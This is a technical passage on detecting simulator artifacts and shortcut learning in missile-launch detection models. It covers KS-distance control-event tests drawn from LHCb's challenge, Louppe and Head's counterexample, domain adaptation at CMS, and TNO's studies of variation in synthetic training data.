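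In a test on photographs, a coloured dot that gave away the class cut accuracy on clean images from 75 to 28.5 percent, and the lens brought it back to 70.5 percent. The lens was less effective against a text watermark across the whole image, which cut accuracy from 79 to 52 percent. The lens raised it to 61 percent.

In launch detection, the lens could remove the missile. In some experiments, the researchers let it alter 2.5 percent of each image without penalty, which is about 1,600 pixels in a 256 by 256 image. A distant plume may cover nine pixels. The assumption that real features are larger than shortcuts is wrong for a target this small.

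Methods that search time series for shortcuts may suit launch detection better, because a fixed start time affects the same frame in every scene. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) presents a method for finding shortcuts at particular points in a series. In tests with planted shortcuts, the method had a success rate of 79 percent. In data sets where one class had a shortcut, it correctly found no shortcut in 83 percent of the unaffected classes.

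To test for diffuse artifacts, developers can remove one level of detail from the images at a time. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes earlier work in which Wang and colleagues removed frequency bands from images one by one and recorded how a classifier's performance changed. The lowest bands contain broad shading, and the highest contain fine texture and noise. If removing the finest detail stopped a model from detecting large, bright plumes, developers would have reason to suspect that it relied on simulated noise or edges. The result would be harder to interpret for a distant plume, because the plume is itself a fine detail.

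*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares saliency maps from three networks: the network under test, one trained on the same task with balanced data, and one trained to recognise the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. The method divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their importance to each network. It then measures how closely the tested network's ranking matches the attribute network's, after allowing for what both share with the balanced network's ranking.

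On faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, these correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 for networks trained on heavily biased data. For faces and chest X-rays, they fell as the researchers made the training data more balanced. People using the method have to name an attribute that correlates with the cue, but they don't have to see the cue itself. A launch-detection team could use "which simulator made this scene" as the attribute, without knowing how the simulators differ. It would need data from more than one simulator and would have to crop the scenes around the missile, because the method assumes that the images are aligned.

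Developers can also examine a network's internal layers. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) found in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* that diffuse and localised shortcuts affect the layers differently. But a network can contain information that doesn't influence its decisions. When Achara and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour, they could predict a person's gender from the internal features almost equally well whether the training data were biased (AUC 0.98) or balanced (0.97). So identifying the simulator from a missile-detection model's internal features wouldn't prove that the model relies on the simulator's artifacts.

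Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any mapping method before trusting it. Developers train a model that is certain to use a known feature, then check that the method reveals it. A launch-detection team could extend this to all four tests by planting a sharp edge, a fixed start frame and slightly reduced noise in separate training sets. Staff who didn't know what was planted would then try to find it. Repeating the exercise with progressively weaker artifacts would show how small an artifact the tests can detect, at least for the kinds the team thought to plant.

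## Tests that use real launches

Developers can simulate space launches and missile tests that sensors have already recorded, and check whether the model gives the real and simulated versions similar scores. These launches serve as control events, which are recorded events that resemble the target and can be simulated. The comparison can reveal artifacts that no one suspected, including errors that every simulator shares.

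### How the test works

Developers start with recorded launches, such as the hypersonic test flight that two US satellites captured in June 2024. For each launch, they enter the type of rocket, its flight path, the satellite's position and that day's weather into the simulator. They render the launch with the same code and settings used for the simulated attacks, then run the detection model on both the recording and the simulated copy.

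One measure of the difference between the two sets of scores is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance:

KS = max | F_sim(t) − F_real(t) |

F_sim(t) is the share of simulated launches that score t or less, F_real(t) is the same share for real launches, and the maximum is over all values of t. If 10 percent of simulated launches and 30 percent of real ones score 0.5 or less, and no other value of t gives a bigger gap, the KS distance is 0.2. The KS distance is the largest gap in detection rate between simulated and real launches that any threshold could produce. It is 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

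The two-feature detector in "Why training favours an artifact over the signature" would fail this test badly. If test launches have the same signature as attacks and, when simulated, the same artifact, the detector's scores average 20 on simulated launches and 4 on real ones, and the KS distance is 0.93. A detector that uses only the signature would have a KS distance of 0, apart from chance variation.

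A large distance can also come from missing variation in the training data or from an error in the simulated copy, such as the wrong cloud cover, so developers should start with bright launches in clear sky. They also have to withhold some recordings from the people who build the simulator. If those people adjust it until its copies match certain launches, those launches are weak evidence of how well it renders others.

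### The LHCb challenge

The control-event test is based on a 2015 competition run by LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. Entrants had to find a decay that no one has observed, in which a tau lepton (a heavy relative of the electron) turns into three muons. Current theory predicts that the decay is far too rare to detect, so finding it would be evidence of new physics. LHCb is still looking for it, and Riccardi (2026) presented a more recent search in March.

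The organisers had no recorded examples of the decay, so they supplied simulated ones and took the background from real data. Training a warning model on simulated attacks and real peacetime scenes follows the same design. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020) explains that an entrant could score highly by choosing features that the simulator reproduced poorly.

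The organisers therefore added a control decay, in which a particle called the D_s meson turns into a pion and two muons. This decay leaves a similar pattern in the detector, and LHCb had both recordings and simulations of it. An entry counted only if the KS distance between its scores on real and simulated control events was below 0.09. The scores also had to be nearly independent of the mass of the decaying particle, because a classifier that selects events by mass can create a false signal. Entries that passed both checks were ranked by weighted AUC.

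An ordinary network can fail the KS check. In *Sim-to-Real Domain Adaptation For High Energy Physics*, Baalouch, Poli and colleagues (2019) trained a small network on the competition's data, and its KS distance was 0.19, more than twice the limit.

But entrants found ways around the checks. The competition attracted 673 teams and more than 10,000 entries, and the top teams reached a perfect score of 1.0 with classifiers that were of little use to physicists. The organisers had expected some of this and offered separate prizes for entries that LHCb physicists considered useful. Likhomanenko, Chrząszcz and colleagues conclude in their review of the competition, *"Flavours of Physics" challenge*, that such a test is difficult to make "hack-proof".

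### Louppe and Head's counterexample

Louppe and Head (2016), in *Pitfalls of evaluating a classifier's performance in high energy physics applications*, showed that a classifier can pass the control test by accident and still rely on simulator artifacts. They invented a problem with three variables:

| Variable | What it helps to distinguish | What it does not help to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
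| X1 | Simulated events from real ones | Real signal from real background |
| X2 | Signal from background | |
| X3 | Control events from the events in the main task | Signal from background |

X1 is the artifact, and X2 is the real evidence. X3 looks harmless because it contains no information about the signal.

Louppe and Head then generated 2,000 small decision trees, which sort events through a series of tests, such as whether X1 is above a certain value. Each tree had at most five end points and used tests chosen largely at random. From the trees with a KS distance below 0.09, the researchers kept the one that best separated simulated signal from real background.

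The winning tree had an AUC of 0.986 and a KS distance of 0.058, so it appeared accurate and free of artifacts. Because the problem was invented, the researchers could also generate "real" signal events, and on these the AUC was only 0.910. The tree used X3 to recognise control events and relied on X1 only for the other events. Its scores on real and simulated control events were therefore similar, even though it used the artifact in the main task.

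The researchers found this tree by trying many and keeping the best one that passed, as developers do when they compare versions of a model. They did not design it to exploit the test.

Louppe and Head also described how to cheat deliberately. An entrant trains one classifier to recognise control events and another, which is free to use artifacts, to find the signal. The combined classifier gives random scores to anything that looks like a control event. According to Likhomanenko and colleagues, an entry that Louppe and Head submitted outside the competition led the rankings for about a month.

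The 2016 version of the talk makes the defensible claim that passing the test does not show that a classifier ignores artifacts. In another version, *Classification with a control channel*, Louppe and Head write that passing reveals nothing about a classifier. This is too strong, since the test did catch the ordinary network trained by Baalouch and colleagues.

### How a missile-detection model could pass

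A model could recognise test launches in the same way, because they usually involve one missile from a known range. Suppose a model uses only the signature for such launches but both the signature and the artifact for everything else. The detection rates below come from the earlier two-feature example.

| Measure | Model that always uses both features | Model that ignores the artifact in test launches |
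|---|---|---|
| Simulated test launches detected | 98.7% | 84% |
| Real test launches detected | 9% | 84% |
| KS distance | 0.93 | 0 |
| Simulated attacks detected | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Real attacks detected | 9% | 9% |

The second model passes the control-event test perfectly but misses as many real attacks as the first.

A warning model must not report a space launch as an attack, so it may learn to tell the two apart. It would then give low scores to both real and simulated space launches, and the KS distance between the two sets of scores would be small whatever the model had learned about plumes. If one part of the model detects plumes and another decides whether they belong to an attack, developers should test the plume detector separately.

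Likhomanenko and colleagues also suggest comparing a classifier's scores on simulated control events and simulated signal events. For the second model in the table, the KS distance between simulated test launches and simulated attacks is about 0.80, which would be a clear warning. However, a good model might also score a launch of one missile differently from a launch of twenty. To check whether the artifact causes the gap, developers can apply the paired test from "Tests that change the simulated scene" to test launches and attacks separately. The second model's reliance on the artifact would be 0 percent in test launches and 80 percent in attacks.

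### Choosing launches that resemble an attack

*The DL Advocate* (Golutvin, Iniukhin and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate how large an error could go unnoticed in a set of control events. Physicists use simulations to estimate a detector's efficiency, the share of events that it records. The researchers trained a neural network to search for the errors in this estimate that would distort the main measurement most while keeping the control measurements within their known limits.

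They tried this on simulated decays in which a particle breaks up through a lighter, shorter-lived one. In the two control decays, the lighter particle had about 0.6 and 0.7 times the original particle's mass. When its mass in the main decay was much lower, the decay products had different momenta and angles from those in the control decays, and a large error in the network could go undetected. When the masses were similar, only a very small error could.

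The same effect could occur in missile detection. Suppose a model detects 90 percent of simulated launches, but on real data it detects 90 percent of bright plumes and no dim ones. Dim plumes make up 5 percent of test launches and 40 percent of launches in an attack. The detection rate on real test launches is then 85.5 percent, only 4.5 points below the simulated rate, and the KS distance can't exceed 0.05. In a real attack, the model would detect only 54 percent of the missiles.

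Golutvin and colleagues found that dividing the control events by momentum or angle would reveal many of the hidden errors. Developers of a warning model could similarly compare scores separately for dim plumes, cloudy scenes and shallow viewing angles. These comparisons cannot cover conditions missing from the recordings, such as twenty missiles rising at once.

### Reweighting the simulated scenes

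Louppe and Head propose using control events to correct the training data as well as to test the model. Each simulated training example x receives a weight:

r(x) = p_real(x|control) / p_sim(x|control)

The weight r(x) is how often examples like x occur in real control events divided by how often they occur in simulated ones. Training multiplies the penalty for an error on x by r(x), so examples that the simulator produces too often count for less.

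The method assumes that the simulator makes the same errors in control events as in the signal. If so, the weights exactly cancel the simulator term in the log-odds given in the section "When only the attacks are simulated". The assumption is risky for missiles, because a simulator that reproduces the plume of a liquid-fuelled space rocket well may reproduce that of a solid-fuelled missile badly.

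Reweighting also needs simulated scenes that look real. In the two-feature example, the weight is e^(8 − 4a), where a is the strength of the artifact. A typical simulated attack has a = 4 and counts about 1/3,000 as much as a scene with a = 2, so a few scenes that happen to have hardly any artifact get almost all the weight.

Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For an artifact that averages d in simulated attacks, the effective share of the training scenes is about e^(−d²):

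| Average artifact strength in simulated attacks | Effective share of the simulated attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.00001% |

Reweighting could therefore correct a slightly wrong noise level, but developers would have to remove a strong artifact from the simulator itself.

Vicens Gaitan, who won one of the physicists' prizes, used a simpler remedy that he called data doping. He added a small number of simulated control events to the training data and labelled them as background. A classifier that treated everything simulated as signal would get these examples wrong. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin note that the number of added events and the complexity of the classifier both need tuning. In missile warning, the equivalent would be to add simulated space launches to the real peacetime scenes. This would make traces of the simulator less useful as a cue, but the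 model could still learn artifacts that appear only in simulated attacks, such as patterns in how programmers script them.

Likhomanenko and colleagues also list training only on real data as an option, with control events in place of the signal. A missile-detection model trained on recorded launches and recorded peacetime scenes could not learn simulator artifacts. It might do worse on unfamiliar missiles, but developers could use it as a baseline and investigate launches that it detects but the simulation-trained model misses.

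### Training a network to ignore the difference

Baalouch and colleagues used the control events during training, in a technique called adversarial domain adaptation. Their network had two outputs, one that separated signal from background and one that classified control events as real or simulated. Training improved the first output while changing the shared layer to make real and simulated control events harder for the second to tell apart.

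Domain adaptation can't work when each label comes from a different source, as in the X-ray study. Control events avoid this problem because the same kind of event appears in both the real and simulated data, so a network can remove traces of the simulator without also removing the signal.

The adversarial network passed the test, with a KS distance of 0.06 compared with 0.19 for the ordinary network. It was less accurate, at 84.0 percent compared with 88.1 percent. But these accuracies were measured with simulated signal events, so some of the ordinary network's advantage may have come from artifacts that would not help on real data.

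The test does not fully support Baalouch and colleagues' conclusion that the adversarial network performs identically on real and simulated data. The network learned to remove the difference between the two from its output for control events, but as Louppe and Head's example shows, it could still use that difference elsewhere.

### Current practice at CMS

CMS, another detector at the Large Hadron Collider, now uses this technique in DeepTau, a network that recognises tau leptons. *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes the version that CMS introduced for data from 2022 onwards.

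The previous version learned only from simulated events. Its scores on real and simulated data disagreed most at the high end, where physicists find the purest samples of tau leptons. Removing the poorly simulated features was not a good solution, because the network needed them and the errors involved combinations of many features.

The collaboration first trained the new version on about 100 million simulated examples. It then added control events from decays of the Z boson into two tau leptons, in both real and simulated form. About 76 percent of the candidates in this sample were really tau leptons. The shared layers of the network followed the gradient

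G = k₁ ∂L_class/∂w − k₂ ∂L_domain/∂w

Here w stands for the parameters, L_class is the penalty for misidentifying a particle, and L_domain is the penalty for confusing real and simulated events. Because of the minus sign, training adjusts the shared layers so that this confusion becomes more likely. The best results came with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 10.

The adversarial training reduced the difference between the real and simulated numbers of control events in the highest-scoring group from 17.4 percent to 0.9 percent. This comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because it used the same 2018 data set as the training. Data from 2022, when the collision energy and the detector's condition were different, provided a fairer test. The training reduced the difference there too but did not eliminate it, and the collaboration expects that retraining on the newer data would reduce it further.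 A missile-warning team might similarly need new recordings whenever it changed satellites.

The new network was slightly worse at rejecting electrons and muons in one range of energies. The collaboration thinks domain adaptation probably caused this by discouraging the network from using informative but poorly simulated features.

CMS physicists still measure a scale factor for the adapted network, the detection rate on real control events divided by the rate on simulated ones, and use it to correct their predictions. The factors are typically within 20 percent of 1 and are closer to 1 than the previous version's. If a missile-detection model caught 95 percent of simulated test launches and 76 percent of real ones, the factor would be 0.8. If that factor also applied to attacks, a detection rate of 90 percent on simulated attacks would suggest a rate of about 72 percent on real ones.

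That condition is easier to meet in particle physics than in missile detection. A tau lepton from a Z boson is the same particle as one from a rarer process, and CMS measures separate factors for different momenta and types of decay. But a space rocket is a different object from a nuclear missile, and there are far fewer recordings of launches than of particle collisions.

### What a small number of launches can show

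The KS distance between two finite samples is almost never exactly zero, even if the model treats real and simulated launches identically. With n real launches and m simulated ones, chance alone produces a distance above the following value about 5 percent of the time:

1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

Developers can simulate each launch many times with different random noise, so the number of real launches limits the test's precision. The last column of this table shows the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the model's true miss rate when it detects every real launch in the test.

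| Real launches | Smallest significant KS distance | Possible miss rate after no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.19 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 3.0% |
| 230 | 0.09 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.3% |

With 50 launches, the detection rate on real launches could be 15 points lower than in simulation without producing a significant KS distance. Even with 230 launches, up to half of all tests could miss a true distance of 0.09.

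LHCb's fixed limit of 0.09 would also be too low for a small sample. With 50 launches, a model that treated real and simulated scenes identically would exceed the limit about four times in five. LHCb could use it because its control sample contained 8,205 simulated events and 322,942 real ones.

A nonsignificant result does not prove that the scores are equivalent. To show equivalence, developers must choose the largest difference they would accept and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Ruling out a KS distance of 0.09 would typically take about 600 real launches, even if the scores did not differ at all. If a model detected 48 of 50 real launches, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 86 to 99.5 percent.

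Even a small sample can expose a strong artifact. The two-feature detector scores on average 16 points lower on real launches than on their simulated copies. With only ten launches, the standard error of the average drop is about 2 points, so the drop would be clear. A control-event test is therefore worth doing even with a few recordings, although it can't certify a model.

These calculations treat the launches as independent, but a hundred launches of one type of rocket from one site provide less information than a hundred varied ones. The limits on the miss rate also apply only to launches like those in the sample. Detecting 1,000 space launches without a miss would not show that a model misses fewer than 0.3 percent of attacking missiles.

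### Telling real scenes from simulated ones

If a separate classifier can tell new recorded launches from simulated ones, the simulations differ detectably from the recordings. Networks have told real sonar images of lobster traps from simulated ones in this way. The missile detector may not use that difference, though. In the two-feature example, a classifier that uses only the artifact would tell real attacks from simulated ones 97.7 percent of the time, but the artifact would not affect a detector that uses only the signature.

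TNO found such a difference in a detector that worked well. In the study that included the sonar experiment, Heslinga and colleagues trained detectors to recognise 15 types of military vehicle in ordinary photographs. One detector, trained on simulated images and 24 real photographs of each type, had a mean average precision of 0.762 on 449 other real photographs.

The researchers then compared the detector's internal features for real and simulated images using t-SNE, a method that draws complex data as a flat map with similar items close together. The two kinds of image were clearly separate on the map, although the detector recognised real vehicles well. This is good evidence that a detector can work on both kinds without representing them in the same way. However, this detector had trained on some real photographs, so the result may not apply to a model trained only on simulations.

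### How much variation the training scenes need

TNO also measured how the variety of simulated images affects performance on real photographs. The researchers began with 800 varied images of each of four vehicle types, then reduced one kind of variation at a time and trained new detectors.

| Property | Full variation | Reduced variation |
|---|---|---|
| Images of each type | 800 | 100 |
| Background scenes | 100 | 4 |
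| Surface textures | 3 or 4 | 1 |
| Versions of each vehicle | Up to 7 | 1 |
| Horizontal viewing angles | Any | 4 |
| Camera distances | Any from 10 to 100 metres | 3 |

They also tried removing the vehicle's tilt and using only its standard equipment. Every reduction lowered the score on real photographs. The scores varied widely between repetitions when they used only one version of each vehicle, probably because some 3D models were better than others.

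These results support varying the scripts of simulated launches in as many ways as possible. The researchers did not test which features the detectors used, so it is unclear whether the added variety stopped the detectors from relying on shortcuts or just filled gaps in the training data.

Adding real photographs made a larger difference. With all 15 vehicle types, a detector trained only on the varied simulated images scored 0.338. Adding two real photographs of each type, 30 in total, raised the score to 0.559. Simulated images with little variation gave worse results than varied ones, even when the researchers added real photographs. The simulated images became less useful as the number of real photographs grew.

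Missile-warning developers might see a smaller benefit. TNO's real training photographs showed the same types of vehicle as the test, whereas developers who have only recordings of space launches and missile tests would be adding examples of related objects, not of their targets.

They would also have to choose between using a recording for training and keeping it for testing. With 50 launches, they could train on 40 and test on the other 10, and do this five times with a different 10 each time, so that each launch is used for testing once. Launches of the same rocket from the same site should stay in one group, or the model could do well by memorizing them. This tests five slightly different models, and a final model trained on all 50 launches would still need new recordings for an independent test.
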